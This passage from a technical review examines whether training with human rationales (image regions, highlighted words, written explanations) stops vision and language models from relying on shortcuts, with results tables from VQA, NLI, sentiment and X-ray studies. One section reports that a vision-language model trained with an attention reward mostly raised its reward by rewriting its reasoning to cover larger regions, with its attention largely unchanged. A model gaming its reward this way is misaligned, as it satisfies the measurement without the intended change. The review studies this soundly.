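Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained both methods with three kinds of bad rationale. They made irrelevant rationales by replacing each human score with 1 minus that score, so the least important objects scored highest. They made random rationales by drawing scores between 0 and 1, which they either kept fixed or redrew after every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. "Open" questions exclude yes-or-no and counting questions, and the last two rows show a method without rationales.

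| Training | VQA-CP, training set | VQA-CP, test set | Test, yes or no | Test, open | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human regions | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random regions | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 59.5 |
| HINT, redrawn random regions | 71.9 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
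| SCR, human regions | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random regions | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.4 |
| SCR, redrawn random regions | 69.6 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.5 |
| Zero target, 1% of examples | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 62.6 |
| Zero target, all examples | 75.7 | 48.2 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 62.4 |

The four versions of each method differed by at most 0.2 points in overall test accuracy, and Shrestha and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between them. Training with regions that changed after every pass still gave the full gain, even though such regions can't teach a network where to look.

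The human regions did have some effect. HINT trained on human regions and HINT trained on random ones were right or wrong on the same questions about 91% of the time, while the two versions trained on random regions agreed 97% of the time. Human regions changed some answers, but made them worse about as often as better. They also made the network's importance scores a little more like people's, with a rank correlation of 0.10, compared with about 0.05 for random regions and 0.01 without guidance. But about 70% of HINT's correct answers still depended most on an object outside the three that people considered most relevant.

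With SCR, human and random regions tied overall, but the results differed by question type. Human regions led to scores almost three points higher than random ones on open questions and more than four points lower on yes-or-no questions. On open questions, however, training with human regions beat the unguided network by only 0.8 points, so most of the gap there came from random regions lowering the score.

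### Forgetting the usual answers

Shrestha and colleagues explain the gains as regularisation: the extra losses interfere with what the network learned in training, including the usual answers. Almost all of the improvement is on yes-or-no questions, where "no" is more common in training and "yes" in the test. Accuracy also fell on the training set and on VQA v2, where the usual answers still help. (HINT's small published gain on VQA v2 came from fine-tuning on the whole training set instead of only the examples with human maps.)

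To test this explanation, they built a regulariser that has nothing to do with images:

L = BCE(P, A) + λ · BCE(P, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, P is the network's scores for all possible answers, and A is the correct scores. The second term pushes every score towards zero, even the correct answer's. When this term was applied to a fixed 1% of the training examples, the network reached 48.9% on VQA-CP, as good as HINT and close to SCR.

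This is strong evidence that the gains didn't require rationales, but it leaves the mechanism unclear. If a network could set each score freely, the second term would divide all its best scores by 1 + λ. The answers would stay in the same order, so accuracy wouldn't change. The benefit must therefore come from how fine-tuning changes an imperfect network as it moves toward those scores.

Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a network that really used the image would improve on both the training and test sets. This doesn't follow, because a network that stops relying on the usual answers may lose accuracy on the training set, where those answers help. The results with random regions are much better evidence than the fall in training accuracy.

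### A method that fails with random regions

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) showed that rationales can help when used with a different set of losses. It trains the network to answer correctly when only the relevant objects remain, to be uncertain when only irrelevant objects remain, to give irrelevant objects no importance, and to match its importance scores to the rationale.

They tested it on three datasets, each with a milder shift than VQA-CP's. For each type of question, 80% of the examples went to one side of the split and 20% to the other. The table shows percentage accuracy on the shifted test sets.

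| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Hiding random objects, no rationales | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random rationales | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS clearly learned from the content of its rationales, since random ones made it worse than the unguided network. But the gap between its last two rows exaggerates the benefit of human rationales, because random ones often mark the real evidence as irrelevant, and VisFIS then trains the network to be uncertain when given that evidence. A fairer comparison is with the best method that uses no rationales, which VisFIS beats by 4.7, 3.1 and 1.9 points.

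Only the smallest of these gains, on VQA-HAT, comes from people marking what they needed to see. They sharpened parts of a blurred image to answer a question, which produced the same kind of maps that HINT uses. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes with exact masks, and GQA's rationales come from annotated objects and the program that generated each question.

The original CLEVR-XAI split also seems to have favoured VisFIS. VisFIS beat the unguided network by 7.0 points on that split, but by only 2.4 to 3.4 points when Ying and colleagues redid the split three times. With LXMERT, a stronger network, VisFIS gained 1.1 points on the original split, and HINT was 0.3 points behind it.

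Their other main result relates accuracy to the plausibility and fidelity of explanations. For 4 million predictions, they checked whether the answer was correct, how well the network's importance scores agreed with the rationale (plausibility), and how faithful those scores were to the network's behavior (fidelity). To measure fidelity, they kept or removed the highest-scoring objects and recorded the change in the network's confidence. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among unfaithful ones, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy.

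This is a correlation across predictions, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, and doesn't show that making explanations more plausible improved the answers. VisFIS was more accurate than the unguided network, but its explanations were less plausible (a rank correlation of 0.23 versus 0.29).

They also tested whether behaviour on edited images, such as accuracy with only the relevant objects visible, helps predict accuracy under a shift. Across models, ordinary test accuracy alone correlated at 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted test. Adding the measures of behaviour on edited images gave 0.852, so they did not improve the prediction.

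### Wrong labels on the objects

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, blame the weak results on bad inputs. The networks in these experiments receive a detector's output. If the detector misses a cow in the picture or mistakes it for something else, rewarding the network for relying on that object teaches it nothing about cows. In their GQA experiments, only 30% of training questions and about 27% of test questions came with all the information needed to answer them.

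The usual way of matching rationales to objects adds more errors because it marks as relevant any detected object whose box overlaps the right place. This method marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, compared with 2.6 when the object's name and attributes also had to match.

To measure the effect of these errors, Reich and Schultz replaced the detector's numerical features with word vectors for each object's name and attributes. They could then correct wrong objects and add missing ones during training. They did not change the test inputs, but they also reported results for only the questions whose inputs were complete. The table shows percentage accuracy on the shifted GQA test. The numbers are comparable only within a column, since both the questions and the training inputs change between columns.

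| Training | Uncorrected inputs, all questions | Corrected inputs and rationales, complete questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 43.2 | 62.5 |
| Guiding the network's own weights | 42.3 | 66.2 |
| HINT | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 42.9 | 64.3 |
| VisFIS | 44.1 | 68.8 |

Of the four methods, only VisFIS helped when the inputs were uncorrected, and it gained less than a point. All four helped once the inputs were corrected. VisFIS gained 6.3 points, and guiding the weights the network itself assigns to objects, which had failed for Selvaraju and colleagues, gained 3.6.

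Bad inputs can therefore hide a real benefit. But Reich and Schultz report no run with random regions under the corrected conditions, so the gains of less than two points for HINT and SCR could still be regularisation. For VisFIS and guiding the weights, there is partial evidence against that explanation, because matching objects by content instead of position added more than two points to each. It added less than one point for HINT and SCR. With LXMERT, HINT lowered accuracy by 2.2 points even with corrected inputs, and SCR made practically no difference.

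The correction also didn't help consistently on VQA-HAT, the dataset with human maps, where VisFIS scored 28.6%, the same as the unguided network. Reich and Schultz attribute this to sparse annotations and to questions that depend less clearly on particular objects. That is plausible, but their good results still come from an artificial setting, where training requires knowing what is in each picture.

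*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) extends their criticism of the tests by checking whether each answer depended on the relevant objects. On a shifted GQA test, an unguided network answered 44.6% of questions correctly, but two thirds of those answers did not depend on the relevant objects. VQA-CP had the same problem. A higher score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the image properly.

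As an alternative, they kept the question but changed the object, for example by turning a cat into a dog in the network's input, so that the correct answer changed too. The same kind of network scored 16.3% on these altered examples after ordinary training and 64.4% after training with corrected inputs. Comparing human with random regions on this test would show much more directly whether human rationales make a network use the right object.

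### Training the attention of current models

Recent vision-language models write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning is another source of rationales. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to whatever it mentions in its reasoning. "Attention" here means the transformer's internal attention weights.

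The Self-Saliency method splits the model's reasoning into steps and keeps those that describe the image, such as "there is a red car on the left". Grounding-DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, draws boxes around the things each step mentions. The attention score for a step is the average attention inside the boxes divided by the highest attention anywhere in the image. If the average is 0.02 and the highest value is 0.10, the score is 0.2. Reinforcement learning then rewards high attention scores along with correct answers and proper formatting. No person has to mark image regions, and the trained model runs without the detector.

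Berger and colleagues compared several versions of the model on 25 benchmarks.

| Training | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without an attention reward | 63.5 |
| Reward for attending to a fixed central rectangle | 63.4 |
| Reward for attending to objects in the question | 63.3 |
| Reward for attending to human boxes (their rerun of an earlier method, Saliency-R1) | 63.6 |
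| Self-Saliency | 64.3 |

The attention reward raised the average score by 0.8 points over the same training without it. Scores rose on 16 benchmarks and fell on 9. The largest gain was on SalBench, a test of fine visual detail, where the score rose from 59.8 to 64.7. The published error bars cover the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs, which could matter for an average gain this small.

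The central rectangle is the closest match to the control used by Shrestha and colleagues. It marks the same place whatever the image contains, and it didn't improve the average, so rewarding attention to an arbitrary place isn't enough to raise it. Berger and colleagues didn't try random boxes. A closer control would give each reasoning step the boxes from another image, which would keep the boxes' usual sizes and positions but remove their connection to the text.

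Such a control matters because the model can also increase its reward by changing its text instead of its attention. After training, its reasoning was about a third shorter and referred to larger regions, which are easier to cover. To separate the two effects, Berger and colleagues ran the models from before and after this training on identical text. In the two attention heads used to compute the reward, the share of attention inside the boxes was 0.462 both times. Across all heads in that layer, it rose only from 0.612 to 0.621. They conclude that the model mainly adapted its text to its existing attention.

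## Do highlighted words and written reasons correct shortcuts in text models?

An annotator can give a rationale for text by highlighting words or writing a sentence. Highlights have produced small or uneven gains, mostly on data from a different source than the training data. Written explanations have done better against planted cues, but the main experiment used GPT-3, a 2020 language model.

### Film reviews with the evidence deleted

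Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko collected highlights on 1,800 film reviews for *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), ten years before Ross and colleagues published their gradient penalty. An annotator marked the phrases that gave someone a reason to see or avoid the film, on average eight or nine per review.

Their classifier was a support vector machine, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. For each highlighted phrase, they made a *contrast example*, a copy of the review without that phrase. The classifier then had to be less confident about the copy than about the original:

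y · (w·x − w·v) ≥ µ

Here x is the review, v the copy, w the word weights and µ the required difference. The label y is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Subtracting v from x leaves only the deleted highlighted phrase, which must contribute at least µ towards the correct label. Training penalizes violations of this requirement but still allows them. Teso and Kersting's counterexamples instead change the *irrelevant* part of the input and keep the label.

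In the two-feature example, deleting the core feature from (1, 3) gives (0, 3), and the requirement becomes w₁ ≥ µ. For µ between 0.1 and 1, the smallest weights that fit the data and meet this requirement give an output of 2µ − 1 on the conflict case (1, −3), which has the correct sign only if µ is above ½. A highlight therefore sets a minimum weight on the core feature but does not directly limit the weight on the shortcut.

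With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, and highlighting only half of the reviews raised it to 91.7%. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the experiment shows that highlights make learning more efficient but does not show that they reduce reliance on shortcuts.

Three of four annotators took about twice as long to label and highlight a review as to only label it, and the fourth took four and a half times as long. If highlighting doubles the time, annotators can label and highlight 800 reviews in the time it takes to label 1,600. Zaidan and colleagues got 89.3% accuracy with 800 highlighted reviews and 88.5% with 1,600 labelled ones, but this slight advantage would probably disappear at the fourth annotator's pace. Highlights look more worthwhile once labels are plentiful. Going from 800 to 1,600 labelled reviews added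 only 1.6 points, and highlighting half of the 1,600 added another 3.2.

### Training attention on the highlighted words

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, guided the attention weights of BERT, a transformer. In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Models can often take a shortcut and get the answer from the hypothesis alone.

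One premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera", and its hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The annotator's explanation mentions the dog, swimming and sleeping. That marks four words as relevant, because "dog" occurs in both sentences, and each gets a target of ¼. All other words get zero. The training loss is

L = L_class + (λ/H) · Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

where dᵢ is the target for word i, aₕᵢ is the attention it receives from attention head h, and H is the number of guided heads. The attention in question comes from a special token whose final representation BERT uses to classify the pair.

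The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 25 runs. All the models learned from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs.

| Test set | How it differs from the training data | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Same source | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI-hard | Only pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MNLI, matched | Different source | 72.28 | 73.19 |
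| MNLI, mismatched | Different source | 72.52 | 73.36 |
| HANS | Pairs on which common grammatical shortcuts fail | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI | Pairs that people wrote to be difficult for models | 31.81 | 31.41 |

The gains are larger outside the training distribution but still small, and there is no gain on ANLI. SNLI-hard tests the hypothesis shortcut most directly, and the gap between it and the ordinary test set shrank only from 10.4 to 10.0 points.

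Which words were highlighted mattered. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets among the words of each sentence, accuracy fell below the unguided model's on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MNLI. This is a better result for human rationales than in visual question answering, where random regions worked as well as human ones. However, human highlights improved on no guidance by less than a point on most of the tests.

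Guidance changed the model's attention far more than it changed its answers. Guiding all twelve heads of the last layer raised the share of attention on the premise and the following separator from 23% to 51%, but guiding only three heads gave higher accuracy.

### Gains on other collections

*ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared 18 combinations of attribution method and guidance loss. It trained a transformer on sentences from film reviews and tested it on other kinds of review. The table shows percentage accuracy for one of the better combinations, which penalises the average absolute difference between input-times-gradient scores and the highlights.

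| Rationales in training | Film sentences (same source) | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Highlights on 5% of examples, chosen at random | 94.4 | 91.6 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| Highlights on 15% | 94.5 | 90.1 | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Highlights on 50% | 93.5 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 89.8 |
| Highlights on all examples | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
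| A list of sentiment words | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 |

Highlights made no difference on the original kind of data but helped on all three other kinds, by up to 5.7 points. However, the unguided model's score on long film reviews had a standard deviation of almost seven points over three runs. The results for partial highlights are also puzzling, because 5% helped while 15% and 50% mostly did not. Some of these differences probably come from unstable training. The choice of loss also matters, since with the same attribution method, a loss that only ranked highlighted words above the others scored 84.5% on long film reviews, well below the unguided model.

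The last row contains perhaps the most useful result. The researchers marked every word that appears in existing sentiment dictionaries, which worked as well as having people highlight words in each sentence. Like the colour rule for skin images, this method replaced thousands of annotations with one decision about the task.

For natural language inference, the same combination raised the F1 score on MNLI from 46.2 to 52.4. On data from the training source, F1 rose from 76.2 to 78.8, a gain that Joshi and colleagues do not count as significant.

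A model can do better on another dataset and still rely on a shortcut. A more direct test uses pairs of reviews in which a small edit reverses the meaning. On this test, the share of cases in which the model got every version right rose from 73.9% to 81.5%. On a similar test for natural language inference, that share barely changed, from 16.8% to 17.5%.

Joshi and colleagues also timed crowd workers, who needed 141 seconds to label a sentence and 263 to label and highlight it, again nearly double. Starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, 30 minutes spent highlighting 16 sentences helped about as much as 24 hours spent labelling 615 new ones. I expect such a large effect from so few highlights to be fragile.

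 On the edited reviews, 48 hours of labelling gave 77.1%, compared with 73.4% for highlighting and 71.8% for neither.

### Why a person's highlights may not suit a model

A highlight can be enough for a person but leave out what a model needs. If someone marks only "swims" and "sleeping" in the example about the dog, a reader who has seen both sentences knows that one animal can't do both at once. A model that receives only those two words can't tell whether they describe the same animal.

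In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2022) tested a trained BERT on only the highlighted text. On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, accuracy rose from 68.1% with the full text to 73.9%. On FEVER, which involves checking claims against Wikipedia, it fell from 90.2% to 89.4%. On e-SNLI, the version of SNLI with human explanations, it fell from 89.7% to 73.9%. Part of the e-SNLI drop comes from the unfamiliar gaps in the text, since a model trained on partial text scored 85.0% on the same highlights.

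Missing words did more harm than extra ones. On MultiRC, the advantage of the highlights disappeared once the researchers removed about 40% of the highlighted words, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. On the other two datasets, removing less than 10% was enough to eliminate the advantage. An annotator in doubt should therefore highlight too much rather than too little, which agrees with the results for loose boxes around objects.

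On MultiRC, 26% of the highlights led the model to a wrong answer. The model would have answered 27% of those questions correctly from the full text, so the highlights turned a right answer into a wrong one for about 7% of all questions.

Carton and colleagues used these findings to improve a two-part model, in which one network selects words and another classifies the text. Their changes included penalising missed words more heavily, selecting whole sentences, and tagging the selected words instead of hiding the rest. The best versions beat ordinary BERT by 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI. The classifier still sees the whole text when words are tagged, so these gains don't show that it relies on the selected words.

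Highlights also can't express anything that isn't in the text, such as the background knowledge and causal mechanisms that Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) mention in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*. Written reasons can express these. But Hartmann and Sonntag add that someone who can label an example correctly may not be able to explain it correctly, and this limitation applies to both highlights and written reasons.

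### Corrections written as rules

A developer who notices that a review classifier misreads slang can write "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, built a system that applies such rules, or patches, without retraining for each one:

Fix(x) = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] · f(x)

The patch has a condition c and a consequence q. The gate g estimates the probability that c holds for input x. The interpreter I makes a new prediction from x and q. The original model is f.

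Suppose the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 0.2 probability of being a positive review, the interpreter gives it 0.95, and the gate is 0.9. The combined probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. For "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant", the gate should be close to zero, so the original prediction stays almost unchanged.

The gate and interpreter learn from artificial examples and could pick up shortcuts of their own, such as copying "good" from the patch. Murty and colleagues therefore replaced key words with invented ones, such as "wug", whose meaning changed from example to example. The model had to read the patch to know what the word meant, and it couldn't infer the label from the patch alone.

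On reviews containing slang, patches raised accuracy from 89.1% to 93.2%. Accuracy stayed at 100% on a control set that used the same words literally. Replacing words lowered control accuracy to 88.1%, and putting the patch in the model's prompt lowered it to 70.1%. Fine-tuning on 16 labelled examples matched the patches on the slang reviews, but control accuracy fell as the number of examples grew. On reviews that mentioned star ratings, fine-tuning needed more than 100 examples to match the patches.

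The gate was less reliable on the task of deciding whether a text says two people are married. Seven patches together raised F1 from 65.5 to 72.9, but six of the seven each lowered it when used alone, because the gate applied them where their conditions didn't hold. Even with all seven, the chosen patch's condition held in only 43% of the cases where the prediction changed.

Patches correct the errors that a developer has noticed and leave the original model unchanged everywhere else. Murty and colleagues wrote theirs after looking at 10 to 20 mistakes, so they would not have known to patch a shortcut that caused no visible mistakes on the available data.

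### Explaining before answering

In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested a method that doesn't require knowing the shortcut. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a short explanation before its answer, using human annotators' explanations as examples. For instance, an offensive post came with a sentence about what it implied.

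Each training set had 1,000 examples and a planted cue that matched the label perfectly. The cue was the length of the text, a verb in the present tense, a plural noun, or membership of a cluster of similar texts, which people would find hard to spot. In the test sets, the cue was not correlated with the label. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns average over the four cues.

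| Task | No cue, label only | No cue, explanation first | Cue, label only | Cue, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more plausible sentence | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Checking factual claims | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
| Language inference | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| Detecting offensive posts | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 |

Explanations helped most where the cue had lowered accuracy the most. Without a cue, they usually lowered accuracy by a few points. Explanations reduced the average correlation between the model's answers and the cue from 0.384 to 0.167, so the model still used the cue to some extent. When text length was the cue for offensive posts, explanations raised accuracy only from 50.4% to 53.4%.

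Explanations are also most likely to help when the cue predicts the label perfectly. Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one cue in the language-inference data and found that explanations helped only when the cue's correlation with the label was above about 0.8. With far more than 1,000 training examples, the benefit could shrink or even reverse.

To test whether the content mattered, they gave each training example an explanation from another example with the same label. On two tasks and three cues, these irrelevant explanations raised accuracy by an average of 2.85 points, compared with 10.25 when examples had their own explanations. Most of the gain therefore came from the explanations' relevance, unlike in the experiments with random image regions. The split is approximate because the paper reports two different label-only scores, 76.0% and 85.8%, for the same task and cue.

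Explanations written by a model also helped, though less than human-written ones. Ludan and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten human examples and the correct labels, and had it write the remaining explanations. Training on these explanations raised accuracy by 8.3 points on factual claims and 10.1 on language inference, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human ones.

### Older models and current ones

These experiments don't establish whether rationale supervision still reduces shortcut use in current language models. The largest model in any of them is the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is several generations old. Ghitu and colleagues found a large benefit when they tested R4 on film reviews in 2025, but they used BERT, which dates from 2018. Berger and colleagues trained a current model, Qwen3-VL-8B, but on images, and they measured general accuracy instead of reliance on a known shortcut.

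Results improved with model size, which gives some reason for optimism. Writing explanations raised accuracy under planted cues by 1.8 points for the smallest GPT-3 model and 6.9 for the largest. Without a cue, it lowered accuracy by 13.2 points for the smallest model and only about 1.8 for the largest. But a 13-billion-parameter version achieved 95% of the largest model's gain, so the benefit may have been levelling off. The comparison is also less relevant now, because Ludan and colleagues measured the benefit against a model that gave only a label, whereas many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, even without human explanations to learn from.

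## Does a better-looking explanation mean that the model has changed?

A better-looking explanation does not reliably mean that the model has changed. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this directly by planting shortcuts, so they could compare what each network relied on with what its attribution maps highlighted. The losses that most improved the maps did little to stop networks from using a shortcut, and a loss that never computed a map worked better.

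### Three planted shortcuts

The images show garments from ten classes, pasted onto small photographs, and the task is to name the garment. Each dataset contained one of three shortcuts:

- **Patch:** a coloured square in the upper-left corner.
- **Background:** a kind of photograph that tends to go with a particular garment.
- **Colour:** a tint over the whole image.

In training, the shortcut (a patch, background or tint) matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 images. With ten classes, 10% would match by chance. One test set kept the training correlation. In another, the researchers assigned the shortcut at random, so a network that relied on it lost accuracy. They also made a version of the data with no shortcut.

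They trained a small convolutional network, ResNet18, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, ViT-B/16. The shortcuts worked as intended, since the unguided ResNet18 did better on the correlated test set and worse on the randomised one as the correlation grew stronger. The transformer started out more accurate and had less room to improve, but its results led to the same conclusions.

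One further test showed only the garment on a plain background, and another showed only the shortcut. Foreground preference is accuracy on the garment test minus accuracy on the shortcut test. A network that gets 60% right on the first and 90% on the second has a preference of −30 points, so it mostly follows the shortcut. The unguided ResNet18 relied mainly on the patch at all three correlation strengths, but on the background or tint only when the correlation was strong.

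### Four ways to use the same mask

The four losses come from VisFIS, a method Ying and colleagues developed for visual question answering. Dembinsky and colleagues adapted them to pixels and tested each one separately. In the table, E is 1 on the garment and 0 elsewhere. A is the size of the input gradient at each pixel, scaled so that the map adds up to 1.

| Loss | Formula | What it trains the network to do |
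|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | cross-entropy(f(garment only), y) | Name the garment when nothing else is visible |
| Uncertainty | KL(f(garment hidden), uniform) | Give all classes equal probability when the garment is hidden |
| Invariance | Σ (1 − E) · A | Keep attribution off everything except the garment |
| Alignment | 1 − cos(A, E) | Make the map resemble the mask |

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Sufficiency and uncertainty alter the training images, while invariance and alignment constrain the map. The researchers covered the garment with a circle because a garment-shaped hole would have revealed the answer.

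The two map losses can rank the same maps differently. Suppose an image has four pixels and the garment covers the first two. The map (1, 0, 0, 0) has an invariance loss of 0 and an alignment loss of 0.29. For (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0), the losses are 0.2 and 0.06. The invariance loss allows the network to rely on one detail of the garment, while the alignment loss rewards covering all of it, even if a little attribution falls outside.

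Sufficiency resembles Teso and Kersting's counterexamples, since both remove the shortcut and keep the label. But a neural network can learn to classify a garment shown without the patch and still rely on the patch whenever it is present. Uncertainty addresses this problem more directly because it penalises confident answers based on the patch alone.

### Better answers and better maps came from different losses

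| Measure | Altering the images | Constraining the map |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a randomised shortcut | Average gains of up to 4.8 points | Average gains of at most 1.6 points |
| Foreground preference | Clear improvement from sufficiency for patches and strong background shortcuts | Smaller and less consistent improvement |
| Share of attribution on the garment | Modest gains from sufficiency, none consistently from uncertainty | Average gains of up to 14 points |
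| Fidelity of the map | Often fell with sufficiency on ResNet18 | Rose in some settings, mainly for gradient-based maps |

The sufficiency loss produced the clearest gains in accuracy, while the uncertainty loss rarely helped. No loss made much difference when the data had no shortcut, and gains were small when the shortcut was weak. Several losses also lowered accuracy on the correlated test set, where using the shortcut helps.

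The benefits of the four losses did not add up when the researchers combined them. The combination helped with some patches, but it often reduced accuracy on the correlated test set more than a single loss did. The researchers had chosen each loss's weight separately, so tuning the weights together might have given better results.

Two of these measures favour particular losses. The garment-only test uses the same kind of image that sufficiency trains on, whereas an unguided network is never trained on garments on a plain background. The share of attribution on the garment is essentially 1 minus the invariance loss when both use the input gradient. Accuracy with a randomised shortcut is the fairest comparison, and sufficiency did better on it than either map loss.

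The researchers checked the maps with six attribution methods. Constraining the input gradient also improved the two other gradient-based maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The improvement was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. If the networks had stopped using the shortcut, these three methods should have shown the change too.

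### Why fidelity can fall when a model improves

When the patch matched the garment 95% of the time, the combined losses raised ResNet18's accuracy with randomised patches. The network also did better on garments alone and worse on patches alone, and its attribution maps moved towards the garment. Puzzlingly, fidelity still fell for all the attribution methods.

The fidelity score comes from erasing parts of the image in two orders, starting with either the most or the least important part according to the map:

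score = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Mᵢ is 1 if the prediction is unchanged after i steps of erasing parts from most to least important, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is defined the same way for erasing from least to most important, and n is the number of steps. Early steps count most, so a good map should give the highest importance to the parts whose removal changes the prediction quickly.

Suppose an image has four regions: a patch, a garment and two empty areas.

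| What the network needs for its prediction | The map's order, most important first | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Patch, garment, empty, empty | 1.55 |
| Patch | Garment, empty, empty, patch | −1.55 |
| Patch and garment | Garment, empty, empty, patch | 0 |
| Patch and garment | Garment, patch, empty, empty | 1.42 |

The first row shows a bad network with a faithful map. The network relies on the patch, so an accurate map has to highlight it. In the second row, the map looks better to a person but does not accurately show what the network relies on.

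Suppose that guidance takes the network from the first row to the third. The network has improved, since it now needs the garment, but it still depends on the patch and the map no longer shows this. The score falls from 1.55 to 0. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise interpret the strong-patch result as showing that training changed the explanation more than it changed the behaviour.

The score could also fall because the evidence in a garment is spread out, whereas a small patch can be erased all at once. If a network can recognise a garment from either its sleeve or its collar, erasing one of them doesn't change the prediction, so even a perfect map scores only 0.55. A network that switches from the patch to the garment could therefore get a lower score without its map becoming less accurate.

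This second explanation would account for the fall for methods such as occlusion, which the losses didn't train directly. Something similar may have happened with sufficiency, which doesn't train maps. When the background shortcut was strong, sufficiency improved accuracy and foreground preference but lowered fidelity for all six methods. Training on images with most pixels removed may have made the predictions harder to change by erasing pixels. A fidelity score is therefore safer for comparing maps of one network than for comparing different networks.

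### X-rays taken from two directions

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found a similar split on medical images in an earlier study, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays taken from the front or the back. Boxes marked the signs of pneumonia. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, but most of those in the test set came from the other, so a network that relied on the view did worse than guessing.

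The researchers compared two gradient penalties with two methods that alter the images. The first penalty is the original one by Ross and colleagues. The second, GradMask, penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. Both of the other methods shuffle the pixels outside the boxes. One trains on the shuffled images alone, while ActDiff makes the network's features for the original and shuffled images similar. The second step of the procedure by Tao and Shokri works in much the same way.

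| Training | AUC, view reversed in the test | Map's overlap with the boxes | AUC, view unrelated to pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Original gradient penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

(The overlap is for input-gradient maps of networks trained with the shortcut.)

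ActDiff had the best AUC under the shift, although its maps overlapped the boxes slightly less than the unguided network's. GradMask had the best maps, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. The increase from 0.20 was still a large change in behaviour, because the view misled the network less. The original penalty changed neither the AUC nor the maps. Its weight may have been too small, since the search stopped at 10 and Ross and colleagues usually needed about 1,000.

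The last column shows that altering the images can reduce performance. When the view was unrelated to pneumonia, ActDiff lowered the AUC by 0.16, while the gradient penalties had almost no effect. An unguided network trained on the same data reached an AUC of 0.76 with a map overlap of only 0.17, so a low overlap is weak evidence that a network has learned a shortcut.

In a second task, the shortcut was the hospital that had supplied the X-ray. GradMask raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.74 and the overlap from 0.40 to 0.57. Training only on shuffled images gave a higher AUC, 0.77, but a slightly lower overlap than training without guidance. Maps and predictions improved together consistently only on synthetic images of crosses. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets and large shifts.

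### Is this Goodhart's law?

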